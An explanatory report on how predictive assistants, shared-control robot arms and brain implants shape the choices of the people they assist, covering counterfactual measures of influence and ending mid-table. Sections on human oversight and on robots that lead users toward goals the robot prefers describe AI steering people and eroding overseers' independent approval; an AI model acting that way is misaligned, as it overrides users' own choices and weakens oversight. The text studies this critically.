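# How predictive AI assistants influence the people they assist

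## What a predictive assistant is and what counts as influence

A predictive assistant is an AI system that forecasts what its user will choose and uses that forecast to inform the user, suggest something or act. For example, when an aunt emails the organiser of a family gathering to ask whether she should bring cake instead of pie, Gmail displays a draft reply before the organiser starts writing. The draft matches the organiser's tone and style, and the organiser can edit, send or ignore it. Google used this example to announce its Suggested Replies feature in January 2026, and BetaNews' *Google is giving Gmail and AI boost with new Gemini-powered features* (2026) quotes it. To personalise a draft, the software analyses the user's past emails for style, greetings, sign-offs and, as a Google representative told Fortune (2026), "what's going on in your life".

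Such drafts reach many people. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* says that Gmail has 3 billion users and promises each of them a "personal, proactive inbox assistant". *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google began bringing a related drafting tool, Help Me Write, to more workplace and school accounts in November 2026.

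If the organiser sends the draft unchanged, the sent message doesn't show whether the software predicted the reply correctly. Without the draft, the organiser might have written something warmer or longer, or asked for the pie after all, but sent the draft because it was there and was good enough.

### Devices that forecast, advise or act

An older debate about brain implants offers a useful way to sort predictive assistants. Gilbert (2015), in *A threat to Autonomy?*, examined the ethics of implants that forecast events in a patient's brain, such as epileptic seizures. He distinguished three forms, according to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A purely predictive implant only warns the patient that a seizure is likely. An advisory implant also recommends a response, such as taking a particular drug. An automated implant forecasts the seizure and delivers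 treatment without first warning the patient or asking for consent.

Warning and advising overlap. The IEET essay points out that a warning implies "do something" because it picks one event out of everything going on in the brain. One device could also warn, advise and act. *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* describes a hypothetical man whose implant texts him after a beer that his chance of a seizure within six hours has risen to 64%. The implant suggests that he skip the next beer and starts stimulating his brain in the meantime.

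Consumer software falls along the same range. Gmail's AI Inbox comes closest to pure forecasting. It estimates what matters to the user and moves a bill due tomorrow to the top of the list. Autocomplete and Suggested Replies are advisory, since they offer a specific option and wait for the user to decide. Shared control falls between advising and acting, and combines the user's input and the machine's action into one movement or command. People under shared control may keep a strong sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, even when the machine mostly caused it.

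Most systems that act are AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools that let them send email, edit files or buy things, for example. With a coding agent, the programmer states a goal and the agent makes the many small choices the programmer left open. According to OpenAI, its Codex agent does this inside a sandbox, a closed-off working area, and can request permission to act outside it.

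Personal agents do the same with a person's daily affairs. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in the UK that November. Muse can make suggestions unprompted and act on details a person mentioned only once, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). For example, it might suggest a dinner-party menu, then account for the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) says Muse will ask for approval before important actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* notes that it completes "low-risk" tasks without approval.

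OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, also appeared in September 2026, and the company has since opened it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". A dot might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The user reviews every purchase. The user can also write rules for which other actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). When a dot has no task, it does background research through read-only connections, which do not let it send anything.

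One dot can therefore warn about a subscription price increase, advise a better time for a training run and, where the rules allow, act alone. Gilbert's three kinds describe single actions better than whole products. Consent also works much as it does with automated implants. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* quotes Gilbert to stress that a patient with an automated implant does not agree to each treatment. The patient agreed to all of them earlier, and a user who lets an agent handle a class of actions alone has similarly agreed in advance.

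A seizure-warning implant and an email assistant also differ in what they forecast. The implant forecasts a seizure, which the patient doesn't choose, and its purpose is to let the patient make the forecast false by taking a drug in time. The warning keeps the patient "in the decisional loop" (Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook, 2018, *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation*). An email assistant forecasts the user's decision itself, and a user who accepts the draft makes the forecast true. Performative prediction is the general name for a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. Naito and Shirado use a narrower term, predictive binding, for people fitting their choice to what they think a predictor expects of them.

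### Influence as a difference

Influence is the difference between what a person does with the assistant and what they would have done without it. This definition is counterfactual because the case without the assistant did not happen.

An invented example shows why this matters. Left alone, a user answers routine emails with a short reply 60% of the time and a longer one 40% of the time. The company then adds an assistant that always forecasts the short reply and preselects it, so that one tap sends it. The user now sends the short reply 85% of the time. The company's log shows a forecast that was right on 85% of occasions, which looks like an assistant that knows its user well. In fact the forecast would have been right 60% of the time had nobody seen it. The other 25 points are influence:

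influence = 0.85 (short replies with the assistant) − 0.60 (short replies without it) = 0.25

Nothing in the log reveals the 60%. Other users with quite different histories would leave exactly the same record.

| Invented user | Short replies alone | Short replies with the assistant | Accuracy in the log | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the default | 60% | 85% | 85% | +25 points |
| Already preferred short replies | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
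| Dislikes the default and resists it | 95% | 85% | 85% | −10 points |

Accuracy measured in use therefore cannot separate forecasting from steering. More data of the same kind would not help, because the user saw the forecast before every choice in the log. Reliance (r), the share of a person's choices that follow the assistant's advice, cannot separate them either. All three invented users have r = 0.85.

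Published figures have this gap. Google's internal data, as Fortune reported them, show that 70% of enterprise users of Help Me Write took the suggestion. The figure doesn't show how often each user did so, and it has no baseline. Taking a suggestion also doesn't mean that the software predicted what the person was about to write, since people can agree with much that they would not have written themselves. In the interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), most participants recalled accepting suggested text mainly because they broadly agreed with it, and many treated it as a template to modify. One participant called a suggestion "fine" but rejected it, preferring to put the point in other words.

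Randomly deciding when users see the forecast can separate the two. A company can randomly assign some users to have the assistant and others to go without. Or it can withhold the forecast from the same user on randomly chosen occasions, while the software still records what it would have suggested. In the invented example, the hidden forecasts would turn out right 60% of the time and the visible ones 85%, so the influence would be 25 percentage points. Even 100 occasions of each kind would give an estimate with a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way.

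The assistant has to withhold forecasts at random. If it withheld them only when it was unsure, users would face the hard cases without forecasts, and the comparison would mix influence with difficulty. Withholding a forecast can also have its own effects. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, a 2026 experiment with an AI that abstained on some cases, found that experts who got no abstentions became less willing to accept advice over time. It concludes that abstention keeps experts receptive. If that carries over to everyday assistants, withholding one forecast changes how the user treats the next. Assigning whole groups of people to get forecasts or go without avoids this problem but gives only an average effect across users.

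The user can also decide first and see the forecast afterwards, which is one of the ways of working that *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) considers. But the paper notes that people anchor on an initial judgement and then adjust it too little, so this method would probably understate the influence of a draft that the user sees before thinking.

Even a good experiment measures only the net effect. The 25 points could mean that the assistant turned 25 in every 100 replies from long to short and changed nothing else. It could equally have turned 40 from long to short and, by irritating the user, 15 from short to long. Either way, 85% of the replies are short. No experiment can settle what the user would have done without the assistant on a particular occasion.

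*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people answering questions with and without AI advice. Those with advice were far less likely to suspend judgement. Paying participants for accuracy did not remove the effect, although it made them more willing to override the AI. A log of the answers people gave with advice would miss this effect, because it would not show when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. The AI in these studies advised on the right answer rather than predicting the participant's choice, so the size of the effect may not transfer to predictive assistants, but the same comparison can be used to study them.

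### Influence, help and manipulation

Influence isn't necessarily bad. An assistant that never changed what anyone did would be of little use beyond saving keystrokes. The 25-point difference helped the invented user if they had long wanted to stop writing rambling replies, but it may have done harm if the replies that shrank were the ones to a lonely parent. Because the number is the same in both cases, telling them apart takes evidence about how things turned out for the user, which neither the log nor the experiment above would contain.

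Whether influence counts as manipulation depends on how it works. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises a model by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman that separates trading, nudging, coercion and deception. In the ordinary sense of those words, a system trades when it offers something the user wants in return, nudges when it arranges the options so that one is easier to take, coerces when it attaches a penalty to refusing, and deceives when it creates a false belief. Preselecting the short reply is a nudge. On a common understanding of the word, it becomes manipulation when it works by exploiting a weakness or by concealment, so that the user's own judgement has little part in the result. This is separate from whether the influence does harm, since manipulation can leave a person better off and honest advice can do damage by being wrong. The model of Burr and colleagues covers systems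 whose reward depends on what the user does, such as a recommender rewarded for clicks, and the worry about exploited weaknesses applies most directly to these systems.

### What human oversight assumes

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person, the overseer, monitors the agent and can approve, refuse, correct or stop its actions. With a personal agent, the overseer is usually the user. Meta gives users of its Muse agent a record of everything it has done and plans to do, and asks for their approval before emails and purchases. A second program called Sentinel must also approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reported that Britain's data protection regulator has obtained a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme from Meta. But the designers leave the user to decide whether a particular email should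 go to a particular person.

An approval is meaningful only if the overseer could have refused. In another invented case, an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of which the user would refuse after reading the facts independently. An overseer who judges independently catches eight of the ten and approves 92 actions in all. An overseer who has come to favour whatever the agent prepares catches three and approves 97. The approval rate rises only from 92% to 97%, but the number of unwanted actions approved rises from two to seven. The second overseer's leaning is influence as defined above, and here too no one could detect it from the record of approvals.

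An agent can shape its overseer's judgement without deceiving them. Gmail, for example, now summarises long threads and drafts replies to them, so a user who reads only the summary checks the draft against an account that the same software wrote. Automation bias and approval fatigue add to the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without adequate checking, even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for permission.

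Good design may make an assistant's influence harder to notice. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, discuss a definition by Gabriel and colleagues on which an AI assistant acts in line with its user's expectations by choosing actions that avoid surprising the user. Put positively, they write, the user should be able to recognise the action as something they "would or could have done themselves". "Would have done" describes an accurate forecast, while "could have done" also admits any action the user will not object to, even one they would never have chosen. An overseer who looks closely only when surprised will approve those actions too.

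## How an assistive device guesses a goal and helps to reach it

A robot arm can fetch a cup for someone who cannot use their own hands, but steering one by joystick is slow. The Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, can move in three directions and turn about three axes. Its joystick controls only two of these six movements at a time, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch between them. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports that people who use such arms generally do not try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

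Shared control reduces the effort by adding the machine's movement to the user's. The device reads the joystick, estimates which object the user wants, calculates how much to help and moves the arm. The user sees where the arm has gone and pushes the joystick again. This cycle repeats 50 times a second in the system that Javdani and colleagues built. Engineers have written each step as a formula, so a forecast's influence on a choice is easier to trace here than in an email assistant.

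### From joystick movements to a probable goal

A single push of the joystick is weak evidence of what someone wants. Users overshoot and correct themselves, or push the wrong way, as Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, point out. The device therefore starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities after every push using Bayes' rule:

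new probability of a goal ∝ probability of the push if the user has that goal × old probability of the goal

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the device rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To fill in the middle term, it needs a model of how people with a given goal push. Javdani and colleagues assume that users are roughly efficient, so a series of pushes is less likely under a given goal the less efficiently it would reach that goal. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, suggest another measure, which is how closely the push lines up with the movement the device would make towards that goal.

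Suppose a coffee cup and a tea cup are on a table, and with each movement the user is 1.5 times as likely to move towards a cup if they want it as if they want the other one. If the device starts with even odds, one movement towards the tea makes the odds 1.5 to 1 that the user wants tea. Four such movements make the odds 1.5⁴ to 1, or about 5.1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84.

Now suppose the user has coffee on four days out of five, and the device starts with a probability of 0.8 for coffee, which makes the odds 4 to 1 against tea. After three movements towards the tea, coffee is still more likely, because 1.5³ is about 3.4, which is less than 4. After a fourth, tea is slightly more likely, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

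| Movements towards the tea | Probability of tea, starting from even odds | Probability of tea, starting from a coffee habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Starting from the user's habit saves effort on the four days when the user wants coffee. On the fifth day, when the user wants tea, the user needs eight movements instead of four to raise the device's estimated probability of tea to about the same level.

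### How much the machine moves

A common way to combine the two movements is a weighted average:

command = (1 − w) × user + w × machine

The user has full control at w = 0, and the machine has full control at w = 1. Some systems keep w fixed, while others raise it as the device's confidence in its predicted goal increases or change it near an obstacle, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a 2025 review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues. The user study in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) fixed w at 0.4, so the user's input had more weight than the machine's.

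A full push towards the tea counts as +1 and a full push towards the coffee as −1. If the user pushes fully towards the tea while the machine pushes fully towards the coffee, and w is 0.4, the command is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the hand moves towards the tea at a fifth of its normal speed. If w is 0.6, the command is −0.2, and the hand moves towards the coffee even though the user is pushing towards the tea.

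Suppose the habitual coffee drinker wants tea one day, w is 0.4, and the machine heads for whichever cup is more probable. The first three pushes each move the hand 0.2 units toward the tea. On the fourth, tea becomes more probable, so the machine switches direction and the hand moves a full unit. The four pushes move the hand 1.6 units in total, compared with 4 units without assistance.

A determined user still gets the tea. Another user might feel the resistance after two pushes towards the tea and settle for coffee. One push towards the coffee raises its probability from 0.64 to 0.73, the device pulls in the same direction, and the user's hand soon reaches the coffee. The log records a correct forecast of coffee, but without the device the user would have had tea.

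A device can also count its own movements as the user's. Javdani and colleagues warn about a common shortcut that compares only the hand's starting point with its present position. Because the assistance helped to move the hand there, the shortcut raises the probability of whichever goal the device already rated likely. If the device in the example gave its own pull towards the coffee the same weight as the user's push towards the tea, the two would cancel, and the probability of coffee would stay at 0.8 however long the user kept pushing.

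Javdani and colleagues avoid this by predicting from the user's inputs alone, but the assistance can still affect the estimate indirectly. Their model treats staying close to an object as a sign of wanting it, even though the assistance may have moved the hand there. The model also assumes that users act without considering the assistance, so it would treat the second user's push towards the coffee as a sign that they had wanted coffee all along.

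### Helping before the goal is clear

Many systems give no help until they are fairly sure of the goal. In a feeding experiment that Javdani and colleagues ran, a system of this kind helped for only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to start. Their alternative, which Javdani first set out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost:

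expected cost of a movement = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after that movement)

If both cups are the same distance ahead, with the coffee to the left and the tea to the right, a step forward saves one step whichever cup the user wants. A device that minimises the expected number of remaining steps can therefore go forward without knowing the goal. A step left saves one step if the user wants coffee and adds one if they want tea, so at even odds it saves nothing on average. If the user's habits give coffee a probability of 0.8, a step left saves 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 steps on average, which is still less than a step forward. Once the hand is level with the cups, however, the device will turn left unless the user has pushed enough towards the tea.

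An ideal version would also plan for what each future push might reveal about the user's goal, but that takes too much computing. The working version assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear at the next step, so it never moves the arm just to find out what the user wants. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) instead designs the assistance to draw more revealing commands from the user. This assistance is meant to influence the user's next command, though the user's goal may stay the same.

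Minimising expected cost also avoids a problem with averaging the user's steering and the machine's. If the user steers left around a glass and the machine steers right, either path would miss it, but the average of the two could hit it.

In the feeding experiment, 23 people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. They tried the joystick alone, blending, the expected-cost method and full autonomy. The expected-cost method was faster and succeeded more often than the joystick alone or blending, though people felt less in control with it. Eight of the 22 participants analyzed never had to switch joystick modes with the expected-cost method.

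Full autonomy was the fastest of the four methods, but it chose the bite itself. One participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With the other three methods, participants said which bite they wanted before they began steering, so the researchers had a record of the goal before any assistance could change it.

The expected-cost method also overrode users at times. When the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. In an earlier ten-person grasping test, some users adapted by letting the machine do most of the moving, which might weaken their skills over time. One never pushed in one direction because the assistance always handled movement in that direction. Fewer pushes also give the device less evidence of the user's goal, so its guess depends more on its starting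 probabilities.

### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the user does, and a device can never infer a goal that is missing from its list. Suppose the device lists only two goals, a tea cup and one other, but the user wants a glass of water just beyond the tea. Every push towards the glass also points towards the tea, and after four pushes from even odds the device gives tea a probability of 0.84. Tea only fits the pushes better than the other listed goal does. The device cannot conclude that the user wants neither, because the probabilities on its list have to add up to 1.

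*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a user who wanted to open a drawer, helped by a robot arm that could recognize only a notepad and some tape as goals. The drawer and the notepad were both in front of the robot, so at first it helped move the arm in the right direction. When the user steered towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck between them. In experiments for *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), a standard system forced users to a wrong goal, which prevented them from pouring.

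The remedy in that second paper is for the device to estimate how well the best-fitting goal on its list explains the user's pushes. When the fit is poor, the device leaves the steering to the user. This method did no worse than standard assistance on a known goal, and on unknown tasks it performed about as well as no assistance until the robot had learned the new task.

Fu and colleagues use a large language model to extend the list of possible goals while the user works. The model proposes goals that make sense given a description of the scene, so after the user opens the oven, it may add putting food inside. If no proposed goal fits the user's pushes, the system returns full control to the user. Twelve participants tried the system on various tabletop tasks and spent less time steering than with earlier methods.

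However, a language model proposes goals that are likely in context. Fu and colleagues give putting a sponge in the microwave as an example of a valid but unlikely goal. People with unusual goals may therefore have to steer without the help that others get. Over months, the extra effort could draw them towards more ordinary goals, even if the device never steered against them. The study measured steering time and user satisfaction, which would not reveal such a drift.

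### A brain-computer interface with an AI copilot

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles used shared control in a brain-computer interface. Participants wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Software decoded the movements they intended, and an AI "copilot" helped to complete them. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions.

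The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* describes a different copilot for each of the two tasks. For the cursor, the engineers trained a neural network for 1.2 million steps by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. For the arm, an image-recognition program searched the camera picture for small cubes and the crosses that marked their destinations. Whenever the user brought the arm within 2.54 cm of an available cube or cross, the arm automatically picked up or put down a cube. The possible goals in the arm task were therefore the cubes and crosses on the table.

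The participant with paralysis hit 3.9 times as many cursor targets with the copilot as without it (almost four times, in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*). The participant also moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, but could not complete the task without it.

A simpler test, with one block and one target per trial, shows how reliable the help was. A trial ended when the user put the block down anywhere or had spent 40 seconds moving the arm. The supplement gives these counts:

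| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed from the waist down | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First without impairment | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second without impairment | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third without impairment | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The difference between the two columns is the copilot's influence, which seems purely beneficial here. The participant with paralysis could move a block only with the copilot, and even then 22 of 32 attempts failed.

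The evidence on paralysis comes from one person. Three other people with spinal cord injuries started the study, but the researchers stopped testing two of them after a day because their brain signals for leg movements were too weak to decode well, and the third left for personal reasons. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the study had no control group and that its tasks did not simulate daily life.

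The researchers also told participants which target to hit and which block to move, so the copilot could change how well people did but had little chance to change what they wanted. Because the researchers knew the goals, they could spot the copilot's errors. In early trials of the four-block task, the arm twice failed to put a block down on a target it had reached and once picked up the wrong block. At home there would be no record of the intended block, and a user might accept the wrong one.

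A copilot can raise someone's overall success rate even as they complete fewer of the tasks it doesn't recognise. Suppose someone attempts 20 tasks a day with an unassisted arm, and succeeds at five of the ten that a copilot would recognise and five of the ten that it would not. With the copilot, they attempt 16 recognised tasks and succeed at 12, and attempt four others and succeed at two. Their overall success rate has risen from 50% to 70%, but they now complete only two unrecognised tasks a day instead of five. They may be glad to spend the day on things that work, or they may have given up something that mattered to them.

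By asking users what they want before each attempt, as in the feeding experiment, researchers could identify goals that users abandon partway through, but not goals they no longer consider. To find those, researchers would have to compare what people attempt in randomly chosen periods with and without the copilot.

### When the robot leads the user

Javdani and colleagues assume that the user's goal stays fixed while the robot helps. Nikolaidis and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2017 because users sometimes choose badly, for example by taking an unstable grip or stacking a heavy item on a fragile one. In their approach, which they call mutual adaptation, the robot tries to lead the user to a better goal and follows the user's choice if that fails.

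The robot estimates both the user's goal and the user's adaptability, a number between 0 and 1. When the user sees the robot heading for a different goal, the model gives the following probabilities:

probability of switching to the robot's goal = adaptability

probability of keeping the original goal = 1 − adaptability

A switch is less likely if the user is unsure where the robot is heading. The model also assumes that people react only to the robot's recent actions. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) applies this idea to people and robots working together.

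Either of two people carrying a table can stop it by pulling the other way, but a joystick user can't stop a robot arm this way, because only the robot moves it. A robot designed only to reach the best goal would ignore the joystick, so Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty for disagreeing with the user. In their experiment, the robot earned 11 points for the better goal and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step of clear disagreement. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, it could disagree for three steps, losing 0.96 points, before the penalty outweighed the extra point.

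In the experiment, 51 participants used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. The researchers asked each person which bottle they wanted to take first, then programmed the robot to treat the other one as better. One group worked with a robot that always followed the user's preference, and two of its 17 members (12%) ever changed goals. In the mutual-adaptation group, 12 of 16 (75%) switched to the other bottle in at least one of three rounds, and nine did so in the last. A third group worked with a robot that went for the other bottle regardless of the user's preference.

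Participants trusted the mutually adapting robot more than the one that ignored them. They rated their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5 on average, which was not significantly different from their rating of the robot that always followed their lead, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. A later overview, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), also reports comparable trust in experiments on manipulation and social navigation. Trust ratings would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a robot had changed its users' goals.

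The bottles were placed symmetrically, and one was "better" only because the robot was programmed to treat it that way. People who switched to it probably had only a weak preference for the other. The result shows that a robot can change a weak preference whether or not its own goal is really better. People might resist longer when they care more about their choice, as they might with the marshmallow.

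Later work suggests that this kind of influence can wear off. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that existing methods changed people's behaviour in the first few encounters, but people then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. For example, a driver may slow down the first few times an autonomous car cuts in, then start accelerating to keep it out. Nikolaidis and colleagues would have missed such a change because they treated each person's adaptability as fixed throughout the task.

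Sagheb and colleagues built robots that keep revising their model of how a person's responses are changing. They tested the robots with 11 people interacting with a drone and 20 driving a simulated car, over more than 25 encounters. These robots kept their influence better than robots using the earlier methods. The researchers count a change in someone's behaviour as influence only if it helps the robot do its task, so they leave out changes that help nobody. Even so, three rounds with two bottles provide little evidence about the thirtieth round, when the user may have learned to resist and the robot to adjust.

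## Brain implants that forecast or act before the user decides

Nancy Smith enjoyed playing the piano until a car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down. Years later, an implant that recorded her brain activity let her play again. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology trained software to recognise which finger she was trying to move, and linked the fingers to keys on an on-screen piano. She could play simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", but sometimes the piano seemed to play without her. "It felt like the keys just automatically hit themselves," she said, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025).

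Richard Andersen, who led the trial, told the magazine that the system detected Smith's intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to. Her piano could respond before she felt she had started. By contrast, the AI copilot for the robotic arm took over only after the user had steered the arm close to a block.

### What the implant detected

Most implants of this kind read the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. Smith had an extra one in her posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning movements. The software had learned to distinguish her finger movements through training that used simple cues and no melodies, so if it played the right note early, the note most likely came from her own plan to play it.

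*Implicit mechanisms of intention* (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on where such early signals come from. In the first, a cue told Smith and another participant with paralysis either to shrug a shoulder or to try to squeeze a hand. They chose when to do it, and used a clock to report when they first felt the urge. Activity in the parietal cortex rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge. Some people had taken the same pattern, found earlier in other brain regions, as evidence that the brain decides before the person does. But in this experiment the activity first changed much earlier, when the cue appeared.

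In the second experiment, Smith decided before each cue whether to take part, and took part in about 65% of 286 trials. Signals specific to a shrug or a squeeze appeared after the cue in those trials, but were missing or quickly faded in the others. According to Caltech's *New Insights into the Neuroscience Behind Conscious Awareness of Choice*, Aflalo concluded that the signals "were not making the choice for Nancy" but helping to carry out a choice she had already made.

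The experiment does not show how she made that earlier choice. The researchers could not detect her decision to take part in the recordings before the cue, which suggests that another part of the brain handles it, and unconscious activity there might have come before her decision. The result still answers the question about the piano, because the software had no access to that activity either.

The third experiment most resembled playing a tune. Smith moved her shoulder, thumb or index finger in any order and whenever she liked. Half of the gaps between movements lasted more than 1.9 seconds. Even in those longer gaps, the recordings contained information about her next movement from about the time she made the current one. Someone playing a familiar melody may likewise have the next note planned while the current one sounds. Aflalo and colleagues speculate that this is why the notes seemed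 to play themselves.

A simple decoder can easily misclassify such a plan as an attempt. It compares the person's brain activity with two patterns, one for rest and one for movement, and picks the closer match. After the cue, the activity settled about halfway between rest and the point at which the decoder would switch to "movement". The activity then drifted closer to that point, and sometimes the decoder switched before the participant felt any urge to move. Aflalo and colleagues corrected this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how one state follows another, so that the decoder responded at the time the participant intended to move. An implant's designers can therefore choose whether it responds to the plan or to the attempt.

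### Acting on a plan the user might drop

The choice matters because people sometimes change their minds. Aflalo and colleagues suggest that early planning signals may help a person check that a movement still suits the situation, and cancel it if not. A device that acts on the plan takes away the time for that check. The device influences only the timing if it makes Smith's piano play a note 300 milliseconds early, but it influences what she does if she would have held the note back.

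Suppose a player plans 100 notes but decides at the last moment not to play three of them. A device that waits for the attempt plays 97 notes. A device that acts on the plan plays all 100 and logs each one as a correctly decoded plan, including the three the player had decided not to play.

The implant's position also affects how early it can act. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) studied a man with paralysis who had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. When the software detected that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. On average, activity in his motor cortex began to rise 14 milliseconds after the moment he reported intending to move. The method could measure this timing only to within about 120 milliseconds, but the activity clearly did not precede the intention by as much as it did in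 Smith's parietal cortex. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, told Scientific American that developers of brain-computer interfaces all hope to reach earlier signals beyond the motor cortex.

Some motor-cortex signals also come before awareness. Synchron makes an implant that lets people select on-screen options by imagining a foot movement. In unpublished work, the company has found an error signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option. Tom Oxley, its chief executive, said that correcting such mistakes automatically would make users faster, but would also mean acting on their behalf.

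In a hypothetical case, a user makes 100 selections, ten of them by mistake. The software flags eight of the mistakes and five selections the user intended. If it replaces every flagged selection and always picks the right option for a real mistake, the number of wrong selections falls from ten to seven, but the software caused five of those seven. If it instead asks the user to confirm each flagged selection, and the user always answers correctly, only two mistakes remain, but the software interrupts the user 13 times.

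### How researchers measure the feeling of control

Smith had lost her sense of agency while the piano played itself. One explanation of how this feeling arises is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will see and feel. If the prediction matches what happens, the person feels that they caused it, and a mismatch weakens the feeling. Other theories put more weight on how the person later compares the result with what they meant to do. Cue integration theory holds that the brain combines several sources of evidence, including feedback from the limbs.

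The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt. A less direct method uses their perception of time. *The psychology of volition* describes the original experiment, in which Haggard and colleagues had people press a button that produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. People perceived the press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier, so the two seemed closer together, an effect called intentional binding. When the researchers used magnetic stimulation to force the movement, the movement and the tone seemed further apart. Researchers often treat intentional binding as a sign that a person feels responsible for the result.

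In some experiments the two measures agree. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* found that people judged the interval to be longer as automation increased, and that these judgements closely followed their ratings of control. But binding can have causes other than a sense of control. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* found binding even in one condition where someone else performed the action, and cautions that some of the effect may come from how the brain combines information from different senses.

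Noel and colleagues found that binding also affects when people think they formed an intention. When the man in their study intended to close his hand and it closed, he judged the intention to be about 70 milliseconds before the movement. When the researchers switched off the muscle stimulation so that his hand stayed still, he judged the intention to be about 200 milliseconds earlier than he otherwise did. When they closed his hand without his intending it, he judged the movement to be about 170 milliseconds later. These figures come from one person with long experience of his implant. If they hold for other people, a device that acts can change when its user remembers deciding, which makes the user's memory a poor check on whether the device acted first.

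### When felt control and actual control differ

Mild assistance can leave the sense of agency intact. Coyle and colleagues had people click on a target while a computer gave varying amounts of help steering the mouse pointer. A tone followed each click, and participants estimated the interval between the two. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports that binding, the perceived shortening of this interval, persisted with mild assistance but fell significantly with medium and high assistance, and that participants noticed the differences in help. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice help towards the wrong goal, because everyone knew which target to click.

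Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) separated felt control from actual control more sharply in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*. Their 15 participants, none of them paralysed, wore electrode caps and moved a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. An arrow showed them which way to move it. In some trials the researchers delayed the cursor's response, swapped left and right, or moved the cursor at random. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

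| What moved the cursor | Trials in which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| Their brain signals, with no added delay | 84% |
| Their brain signals, delayed by 3.75 seconds | 58% |
| Their brain signals, with left and right swapped | 20% to 34%, depending on the delay |
| A random program | 39% on average |

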